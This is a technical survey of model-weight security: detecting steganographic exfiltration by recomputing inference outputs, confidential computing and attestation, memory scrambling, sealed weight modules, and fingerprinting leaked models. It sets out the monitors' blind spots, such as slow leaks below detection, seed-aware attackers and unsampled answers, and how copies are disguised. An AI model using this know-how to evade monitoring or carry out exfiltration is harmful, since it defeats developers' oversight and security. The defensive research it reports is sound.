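A gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model version. The trusted server picks logged answers at random and runs each one, with its prompt, through its own copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, so checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. The trusted server then regenerates the random numbers from the seed, works out which token the model should have produced at each position, and compares it with the token the customer received.

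A difference between two runs of the same calculation doesn't prove interference, because processors round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. That order changes with the hardware and with how many customers the machine is serving. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens still matched. In most of the rest, the top candidates had such similar scores that a tiny error changed which token was chosen.

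The scheme therefore scores each token by how easily honest error could explain it. In the version that Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use for comparison, the score is

likelihood score = ln Φ(−gap ÷ (*s*√2))

The gap is the winner's total minus the total of the token actually sent, *s* is the assumed size of the numerical error, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. In an invented example, a model is completing the sentence "She sat down on the", with *T* and *s* both equal to 1.

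| Token sent | Logit | Random number | Total | Gap | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rug | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
| sofa | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| piano | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 4.7 | −7.7 |

The server should send "rug". A small error could explain "sofa", but "piano" would be very hard to explain, even though a perplexity filter might let it through.

The operator sets a threshold, such as −5, and treats every token that scores at or above it as safe. Rinberg and colleagues divide the remaining tokens by how highly the model ranked them before the random numbers were applied, calling those near the top "suspicious" and those further down "dangerous". In their main results, the dividing line is rank 8.

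From this classification, the defender can calculate the most information anyone could hide. A position where the check would accept only one token can carry no hidden information, because the sender has no choice. If the check would accept *n* tokens, the position can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. Suppose 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. The average is then at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if the sender could choose freely from a vocabulary of 200,000. A suspicious token counts as 3 bits (log₂ 8) and a dangerous one as the full 17. With this approach, the defender doesn't have to guess which method a thief will use to hide information.

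### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They used 500 prompts from real conversations and let each answer run to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scheme cut the usable share of the channel to under 0.5%, slowing exfiltration by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

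The 200-fold slowdown is measured relative to a thief who uses the entire channel, whose answers would be gibberish that any perplexity filter would catch. The slowdown would be smaller for a thief who already had to write readable text. The 200-day estimate is probably too short, because it assumes the thief could fill every byte of text, when a four-byte token can carry only about 17 bits of data instead of 32. With that correction, the theft takes about 380 days.

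The false-positive rate, meaning the share of honest tokens that the scheme labelled dangerous, was below 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A service that handles 250 billion tokens a day and checks them all would have up to 25 million false alarms daily.

Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reported a test of the obvious rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. On series of 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of the harmless series and missed every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed.

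Their own test collects evidence across whole answers. It records whether each answer contains a mismatch too wide for honest error to explain easily, using seven different thresholds for "too wide". Trusted traffic first shows how often honest answers cross each threshold, and the test uses a cautious upper estimate of that rate, *q*. For each threshold the evidence starts at 1, and after every answer the test multiplies it by

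1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer crossed the threshold and 0 if it did not, and λ controls how strongly the test reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 2, an answer that crosses the threshold multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.8. If honest answers cross it 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so honest traffic has no tendency to build up evidence. The test raises the alarm when the average over the seven thresholds reaches 200. Under its assumptions, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on.

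The test raised no false alarms in the experiments. It detected every leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Leaks by an attacker who knew the seed were much harder to detect, and the results varied with the model and the speed of the leak. On Qwen3-32B, the test detected the two faster leaks every time and the slowest in about 6% of series. On Llama-3.2-3B, it always detected the fastest leak and never the slowest. It detected almost nothing on OLMoE-1B-7B and nothing on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used for the earlier paper's main result.

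Those last two models make more errors even when no one is stealing weights, which makes theft harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and a rounding error may change which part they use. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. Each model's series all came from the same 250 test answers, reshuffled 1,000 times, so the experiments show less about other kinds of traffic than the number of series suggests.

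### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Against these defences, a thief must choose how quickly to send the weights out. Sending them in a few days requires using most of the outgoing traffic. The upload limit slows this down, and the filters catch answers that are no longer readable.

Recomputing the answers is most useful when the thief sends data at an intermediate speed, disguising it well enough to pass the filters but still changing more tokens than honest error would. The 0.5% limit comes from honest traffic, in which few tokens were suspicious, so an operator who ignored a rise in suspicious tokens could lose data faster than the limit implies. A test that adds up evidence across answers, like the one Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built, can detect such a rise.

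The operator may never detect a slow theft, because it stays within the range of ordinary error. The fastest leak that the October test missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. For a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day, that is a little under 1 gigabyte a day. Even if the thief controlled every answer, stealing a terabyte would take about three years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets can still leak at slow rates. An encryption key is only a few hundred bits long, so the developer has to keep keys off these servers.

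### What the scheme takes on trust

Rinberg and colleagues list several conditions, some of them demanding. An intruder must not control the trusted server, or they could make it approve everything. The logs must be complete and impossible to alter afterwards. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the trusted server will check, or they could hide data only in the others. The seeds must come from a source that neither the intruder nor a customer can influence. The scheme also assumes that no information leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.

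These conditions shift the security problem to the trusted server, which is easier to protect than the machines that serve customers because it can be slow, run simple code and have almost no connection to the outside. It can also be small, since it only has to check a sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, although the test still has to detect it. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one checking processor for every 200,000 that serve customers would be enough.

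The October test also requires the operator to measure honest error while the servers are known to be clean. If an intruder were already stealing weights, the baseline would include the theft. New hardware or a change in what customers ask can also make the baseline wrong.

Checks work better when the server generating an answer and the one checking it use the same processors. Karvonen and colleagues found that small faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B's output were hard to distinguish from ordinary computing error when the processors differed, but easy when they matched. A developer can also make its computations exactly repeatable on fixed hardware. Correctly generated answers would then always match, and no one could hide data in a checked answer's choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60% more computing, which is a lot for a company that is short of processors.

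They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model draft text for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions would give a thief more acceptable tokens to choose from. They also did not settle whether a thief could find prompts that produce unusually many close calls. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote all three papers on recomputing answers, so the evidence comes from a small, connected group. An attempt by outsiders to defeat the scheme would be better evidence of its strength than another test by its designers.

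Recomputing answers also reveals ordinary faults, which gives developers another reason to build the check. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks. Their method detects deliberately introduced errors of this kind, usually within a few thousand tokens. A company that installs the check to maintain quality also gets some protection against theft at little extra cost.

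Greenblatt also pointed out that no limit on uploads can stop an intruder who controls the servers from running the model there without the usual monitoring. He thought this was probably much less harmful than stealing the weights, but could still cause huge problems. Someone could also get around an upload limit by physically carrying the weights out. To prevent this, he proposed a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another.

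## Protecting weights inside the hardware

Searching everyone who leaves a building only helps a developer that controls the building. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run models on cloud companies' machines, and some developers install closed models on a customer's premises. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone with enough control over the machine can then read them.

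Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware stops all other software on the machine, including the main operating system, from reading it. Mathematical methods can also compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential language-model services, they are too slow for a service that answers people live.

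### How the machine gets the key

A developer that rents a distant machine cannot inspect it, so it needs some other way to decide whether the machine should get the key to the weights. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The accounts in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and in *EnclaveX*, by Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), give roughly this sequence:

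1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the rented machine, but keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. As it starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the number.
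3. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, starts in a confidential mode and produces a similar record of its own internal software. It signs the record with a key that can be traced to a secret the manufacturer fused into the chip. The record also includes a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. A verification service checks that the signatures are genuine, that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificates behind them, and that the hashes match a list of approved versions.
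5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the confidential virtual machine. The software there decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer with the badly protected backup, rents such a machine, and a technician at the cloud company replaces Alder's program with one that also copies the weights to a hidden disk. The new program has a different hash, so the check fails and the key server does not release the key. The technician cannot read the terabyte of encrypted data.

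The check usually happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual answers. Setting it up is harder because processors and GPUs from different makers report in different ways. Gekker and colleagues list common attestation formats among the things the industry still lacks. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a set of weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

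### Who is shut out, and whom the developer still trusts

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights from the cloud company's administrators, the software that divides a machine among customers, and the other customers. All of them may still be able to disrupt the service. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University note that whoever controls the host machine can shut the work down at will. This is acceptable for weight security because stopping the service does not leak the weights.

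The developer still has to trust the chip makers, usually NVIDIA together with Intel or AMD, because their keys authenticate every report. The developer can't easily check that this trust is justified, because NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of its design and keeps most of the relevant code closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, talks and the behaviour of NVIDIA's drivers.

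The developer also has to trust all the software inside the isolated area. Attestation shows that a machine loaded an approved program, but that program may have flaws. An intruder who takes over the program after it receives the key can read the weights. Confidential computing therefore does not replace upload limits, which restrict what such an intruder can send out.

People can also have legitimate access to the isolated area. Many companies manage their servers with a system called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that Kubernetes administrators can normally open a session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. If the cloud company runs Kubernetes for the developer, its staff can therefore enter the area that was supposed to exclude them. To address this, EnclaveX checks the AI program as well as the virtual machine, and releases the key only to that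 program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. The extra check had no measurable effect on speed compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

NVIDIA now sells AI laboratories another option, which it calls Confidential Bare-Metal. The model's owner controls and verifies an entire dedicated server and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This excludes the provider's administrators but not the owner's, so the earlier arguments for short access lists still apply.

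### What it costs

The loss of speed could be severe on older chips. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on an H200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 63% when the model handled one request at a time, and by 35% when it handled 64 together.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports much smaller performance losses on the next generation of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid used one machine with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test with confidential computing on and off. They kept the disks, model and GPUs the same, so any difference in performance should come from the protection.

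| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% fewer |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with modified software | Usually about 1% fewer, 6.5% in the worst case |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% fewer |
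| Training on eight GPUs at 16-bit precision | 11% to 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs at 8-bit precision | 24% more time per step |

The GPU's own calculations are about as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode. The delays arise when instructions or data move between chips, because each transfer now involves encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test on standard software, generating one token for each of eight requests in a single step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. The software sent about 185 instructions per step, so the extra 12 microseconds per instruction added about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly all of the difference. Engineers can remove most of this delay by bundling the instructions.

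Another delay came from copying each finished token back to the processor. In confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy before continuing, which explains the 34% to 39% loss in the table. Moving the copying to a separate worker process removed almost all of it.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the capacity of those links by 10% to 18%, which matters most when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, as in training and reading long prompts. Four GPUs slowed down less than eight because they exchanged less data, and they still produced 94% as many tokens as they did without encryption.

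Much of the improvement since Hopper probably comes from software. On standard software, an 8-billion-parameter model lost about as much performance on Blackwell as a model of that size had lost on the H200 with 64 requests. The comparison is loose because the models and programs differed, but a company that buys Blackwell GPUs and changes nothing else could see less improvement than it expects.

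A service that needs 10,000 GPUs would need about 300 more to make up for a 3% loss, but about 5,400 more to make up for a 35% loss. At 3%, cost is no longer a good reason to leave a valuable model unprotected.

NVIDIA's own figures are similar. In July 2026 it reported testing a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 GPUs in 14 settings. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, or about 4% on average. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but throughput fell by 2% or less in only two settings.

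Small differences in the benchmark by Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, mean little because one workload lost 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another. The 3% figure for that workload comes from two sets of five repeats. The loss also depends on what customers ask for, and it rose to about 14% on eight GPUs when answers were only 256 tokens long.

The largest models may be harder to protect. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a model like Kimi K3, which takes up at least 2.8 terabytes, has to be spread over several machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this setup, but they expect it to be harder because confidential mode blocks the direct network route between GPUs in different machines, and data must instead go through the CPUs. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin system protects 72 GPUs as a single unit, which would provide enough memory for the largest current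 models.

### Which developers use it

Google has said publicly that it uses confidential computing to protect Gemini, a leading model. IT-Online quotes Sachin Gupta, a vice-president at Google Cloud, on bringing Gemini to customers' own premises with this technology and Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA reports that SpaceXAI and Dell also use confidential computing to protect model weights on machines at customers' sites.

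Developers have the most to gain in these deployments. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model. The leak would have been much harder if the customer had received only encrypted weights, with a key that only an approved machine could obtain.

Apple's use is larger, but its main purpose is privacy. According to NVIDIA, Apple's Private Cloud Compute now runs on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud as well as in Apple's own data centres, using models that Apple and Google built with Gemini technology. The stated aim is to stop anyone, including the people who built the system, from seeing users' data. The same isolation can protect weights, but a company that installs it for privacy may not have set it up to keep its own staff from accessing them.

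OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at an earlier stage. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the services that answer customers' requests. Anthropic has also co-written a white paper on how such a system could work. These projects show serious interest, but they are not evidence that either company already protects its main service this way. Much of the evidence for finished deployments comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

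### What remains exposed

Gu and colleagues explain that a GPU needs the weights in readable form in its own memory to run a model. On the H100, the Hopper chip they studied, the hardware controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt its contents, so someone who got around the access control could read the weights.

Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but they did not test any security property. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that Blackwell, like Hopper, only controls access to the memory, because encrypting it would slow down every calculation. This reasoning is plausible, but the study cited for it is the one on the H100. Until NVIDIA or an independent test settles the matter, a developer should assume that the weights are readable in Blackwell's memory.

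NVIDIA's design protects against only some physical attacks. NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may watch the link between processor and GPU, or remove the GPU from the machine, so the design encrypts the link. It is not meant to stop someone who opens the chip's packaging to reach the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may be enough to stop a dishonest technician, but a state that controls the data centre can sacrifice many chips.

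An attacker can exploit a flaw in the trusted software or the processor to defeat the protection without physical access to the hardware. The GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine, so a break-in there exposes whatever the GPU holds. Researchers have published numerous flaws in the AMD and Intel technology that isolates these virtual machines, and the vendors address them through firmware and microcode updates. A developer can remove outdated versions from the approved list used for attestation, so that an outdated machine does not receive the key.

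### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect weights when an attacker gets a raw copy of GPU memory or of the data being sent to it. Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so an attacker can fairly easily rebuild a working model from such a copy. CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and scatters their pieces across the memory. It also fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone secretly copying data over it. The serving software tracks where each piece is, so the model works as before.

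The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, running on L40S GPUs. With ordinary software, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They also emulated an attack on the traffic to the GPU, using a small two-class classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

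Shuffling the pieces once at startup did not measurably slow the models' answers, though the extra traffic added about 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest. The protection needs no special hardware, so a developer could use it on GPUs that lack a confidential mode, or combine it with confidential computing on those that have one.

Jain and colleagues have the ambitious goal of making a model cost more to rebuild than an equivalent one would cost to train. An eight-hour test does not come close to showing that they have achieved it. Both attacks tested were designed for orderly memory, and an attacker who knew about CloakLM might do better. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around it. CloakLM increases the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, which is a useful but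 modest slowdown.

CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and the serving software can be trusted, since they have the information needed to put the pieces back in order. It therefore does nothing against an intruder who controls the server. It makes sense as a low-overhead extra layer against outsiders who can reach the hardware, but a developer that can't trust the machine's operator needs confidential computing first.

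### A sealed module for the weights

The proposed secure weight module would change the hardware itself. It would store the weights and do all the calculations with them inside one tamper-resistant case. Prompts would go in and answers would come out, but the hardware would have no command for reading the weights. Gekker and colleagues rank the proposal eighth in importance among their priorities, four places below confidential computing.

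Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have none of this general-purpose software. Its memory would have one area for the weights, which the owner could write only once, and another for prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would prevent weights from passing into the second area. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations, and the module would erase its secrets if it detected tampering. The module might also be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property. Gekker and colleagues think such a proof is probably impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors.

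Banks and other companies already use sealed devices, called hardware security modules, to guard encryption keys. These devices contain fairly simple circuits, whereas a module for weights would have to enclose the equivalent of a full GPU. The main standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production.

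That delay is a serious drawback because the proposed chip would run only transformers, the design behind today's language models, so a developer would be betting years ahead that its best model will still be a transformer. A write-once store would also be awkward for companies that update their models often. The module would better suit a government that wants to run one very sensitive model for a long time. Gekker and colleagues intend it for the most sensitive deployments, at SL5, and suggest keeping the performance loss below 10%.

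The module would not prevent distillation, however well it protected the weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it could return less detail, hide the model's reasoning, add a controlled amount of noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Several of these measures would make the answers less useful to honest customers. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a device that guards keys can safely offer, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

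## Recognising a leaked model from its weights

A copy of a leaked model may turn up on a file-sharing site, on a seized disk or inside a competitor's product. An investigator who obtains the file can compare its weights with the developer's own. Matching hashes identify an exact copy, but any change to the weights changes the hash, and people who use a leaked model are likely to make several changes. They may fine-tune it, store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), remove parts of the model (pruning), or average its weights with those of another model (merging).

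They can also rearrange the weights without affecting the model's answers. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary as long as the neighbouring layers match it. Two files can therefore look completely different and still hold the same model.

A useful identifying trait has to survive all of these changes and still differ between unrelated models. Similar behaviour is a poor guide to whether models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared models' next-word predictions and found that CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did.

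### Testing for independence

Zhu and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether a suspect model is independent of the original. Training begins from random weights, and they call two models independent if their developers drew those starting weights separately, even if both models learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers through distillation. They assume that the suspect is independent and calculate a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity as they observed if that assumption is true.

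The method makes use of the arbitrary order of the units. Fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place, so unit 500 of a descendant still resembles unit 500 of its parent. In independent models, unit 500 of one is no more like unit 500 of the other than like any other unit. The investigator can therefore shuffle the units of one model many times and measure how similar each shuffled version is to the suspect:

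p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar as the original) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version can produce far smaller p-values. It pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, checks whether the two have the same position, and combines the evidence from all layers. The calculation is exact if the developer's training method treated all units alike, which is usually true, and it doesn't require trusting whoever made the suspect model.

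The similarity lasts through much further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. Comparing the two models still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Zhu and colleagues got the same result when they compared Llama 2 with miqu, a model leaked from one of Mistral's customers, which confirmed that Mistral had built miqu on Llama 2.

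Shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another for models that may have been disguised. It uses two sets of weights in the same layer, called "gate" and "up". The researchers conjecture that any reordering that preserves the model's answers must rearrange both sets in the same way. The test runs text through the two models and matches their units twice, once using the outputs of the gate weights and once using those of the up weights. If the models are related, the two matchings agree.

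This version also works on models with different architectures, and it can show which layers of a large model someone reused in a smaller one. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced any one of the 32 layers of a Llama 2 descendant and trained the replacement from scratch. Its results are not guaranteed to be true p-values, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights and compared them at four points in training. The results ranged from 0.027 to 0.809. The lowest might look suspicious, but it is nowhere near the values for related models.

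Neither test can tell whether one model descends from another or the two only share an ancestor. Miqu would match every other descendant of Llama 2, so an investigator trying to show that a file came from Mistral would need evidence specific to Mistral's training. This is less of a problem for a developer that trained its model from scratch and never published it, because any related model must come from a leak.

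### Traits that reordering cannot change

Another approach is to measure something that stays the same when the units move. Here is a small matrix of weights, with a copy whose rows have changed places:

```
A = | 3  0 |        B = | 4  5 |
    | 4  5 |            | 3  0 |
```

No entry of A matches the entry in the same position of B. But A turns the inputs *x* and *y* into the outputs 3*x* and 4*x* + 5*y*, and B gives the same two outputs in the opposite order. For both matrices, the sum of the squared outputs is

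(3*x*)² + (4*x* + 5*y*)² = 25*x*² + 40*xy* + 25*y*²

Among inputs with *x*² + *y*² = 1, this sum is largest when *x* = *y*, where it equals 45, and smallest when *x* = −*y*, where it equals 5. The square roots of these two numbers, about 6.7 and 2.2, are the matrix's singular values. They are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix can stretch an input, and swapping rows doesn't change them. Small changes to the weights can shift them only slightly, so fine-tuning also tends to leave them nearly unchanged.

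*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from a model's query and key weights, which determine which earlier words the model attends to. Fine-tuning tends to alter these weights less than those that carry content. For each of the first eight layers, SELF multiplies the query and key matrices together in two ways, then takes the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. Both are measures of how much a matrix stretches its inputs. Using these products also cancels out disguises in which changes to the query weights offset changes to the key weights.

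The result, after scaling, is a list of 4,096 numbers for each model. SELF's score is the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists, and a score below 24 means the models are probably related. Llama 2-7B was 0.02 from a 4-bit copy of itself, 0.8 from its chat version and 12.7 from CodeLlama. The closest of ten unrelated models was 34.5 away. A model made by merging three others scored about 2 against each parent. Heavy pruning was the hardest case, and one model cut from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters scored 23.3, just under the limit.

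SELF also recognised a copy whose safeguards had been removed. An "abliterated" version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.633, the same as the official version trained to follow instructions. Whoever removed the refusals had apparently not changed the query and key weights.

In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, proposed a much shorter fingerprint. It uses only the gate weights, which control how strongly each intermediate result in a layer passes through. For each layer, the method divides the largest singular values by their total to get shares *s*, and then calculates

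*f* = exp(−sum of *s* × ln *s*)

The singular values of matrix A have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so *f* is about 1.75 out of a possible 2. This means the matrix spreads its stretching over the equivalent of about 1.75 directions. The method divides a model's layers, in order, into eight groups and averages *f* within each group. The score for two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight averages, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

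### How often the tests are wrong

| Method | Models tested | Related cases detected | Unrelated cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | 21 models with Llama 2's 7B architecture, in 210 pairs | All 69 pairs | Investigator chooses the rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, SELF | 65 models from seven families | 97.9% | 1% |
| He and colleagues, small test | 29 pairs | All 15 pairs | None of 14 pairs |
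| He and colleagues, larger test | 120 pairs drawn from 25 models | 27 of 30 pairs | 4 of 90 pairs |

The small test by He and colleagues was evidently too easy, since an older method also got every pair right. Their larger test is more informative, but its result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it uses the 64 largest singular values per layer, the best of four settings tried on the same pairs. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the method detected 83% of related pairs with 64 values, but only 43% with the 128 used in the small test. Eight numbers may be too few to tell models apart, because two unrelated models whose values both rise steadily from the first layers to the last will correlate well.

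SELF's results have a similar weakness, because Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of 24 partly for its accuracy on the same 65 models. This weakness matters less here because any limit from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small proportion of the original's weights.

A false-positive rate of 1% is acceptable for choosing which files to examine but far too high for an accusation. An investigator who checked 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 100 with SELF, and more than 400 with the October method if the error rate in its larger test holds. The exact independence test can be made as strict as the case requires. At a threshold of one in a billion, a million comparisons with unrelated models would produce 0.001 false alarms on average. It makes sense to screen with a quick fingerprint and then apply the independence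 test to the few files that match.

Short fingerprints also help closed developers, who will not want to hand their weights to an outside examiner. A developer could deposit the 4,096 numbers of its SELF fingerprint with a trusted third party before any dispute arises. The independence test, by contrast, requires someone to hold both sets of weights.

SELF and the October method also use only the weights, which protects the accused because an accuser can't skew the result by choosing the test text. Some other fingerprints depend on the text that the examiner runs through the models, and Zhang and colleagues showed that an accuser could choose text that raised the similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95%.

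Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models. SELF's benchmark stops at 14 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues tested only four models with 70 billion. The most valuable closed models are probably much larger than any of these. According to He and colleagues, larger models, merging and chance matches in big collections are open problems.

### Family trees of public models

A leaked model may have been passed on several times before anyone notices it, so the investigator may want to find the first copy. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that uploaders name the parent model, the one theirs was derived from, for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face.

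An earlier paper from the same group, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone. Models with similar weights are probably parent and child. To decide which is the parent, the method counts extreme weights, which become more common during a model's initial training and less common during fine-tuning. On four collections of 105 image-recognition models each, it placed 83% to 100% of the links correctly. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced its accuracy by only four percentage points.

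Real collections were much harder. On three families from Hugging Face, based on Qwen, Llama and the image generator Stable Diffusion, the 2024 method recovered 33%, 19% and 51% of the links. The 2025 version recovered 79%, 80% and 85%, mostly by using patterns in how people share models. Parents appear online before their children in 99.73% of documented cases, and quantised copies almost never have children. The 2025 version also allows for merged models with more than one parent.

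A leaked closed model would probably appear in such a map as a family whose oldest member has no known parent. The developer could then compare that one model with its own weights instead of testing every descendant. But the rule about upload dates is based on how ordinary users behave, and it would give the wrong result if a leaker posted an altered copy before the original.

### Marks planted on purpose

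Every authorised copy of a model has the same natural fingerprint, so these tests cannot show which recipient leaked it. To identify the recipient, the developer would have to plant a different watermark in each copy.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, describe one way to mark weights. The developer adds a small amount of random noise to part of one layer and keeps a record of the noise as a secret key. To test a piece of text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. This set of changes is called the gradient. The score is

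score = (key · gradient) ÷ (*σ* × length of gradient)

where *σ* is the size of the noise and the dot product measures how well the key and the gradient line up. If the marked model wrote the text, they tend to point the same way. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the score follows the standard normal distribution, and it exceeds 3.1 about once in 1,000 cases. An investigator who holds the suspect file can generate as much text as the test needs.

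Block and colleagues found that GaussMark caused essentially no loss in the quality of the model's writing. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a less favourable balance between quality and detectability for a version of GaussMark adapted to diffusion language models, which it was not designed for. The paper used this version as a comparison for its own method.

The mark survives some edits to the text, including adding or deleting words and translating it into another language and back. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chenchen Gu and three co-authors in which models learned to write watermarked text, but further fine-tuning weakened this behaviour. GaussMark's noise is not learned through training, so it may last longer under fine-tuning, but a developer should measure this before relying on it. The evidence of durability is much stronger for natural fingerprints.

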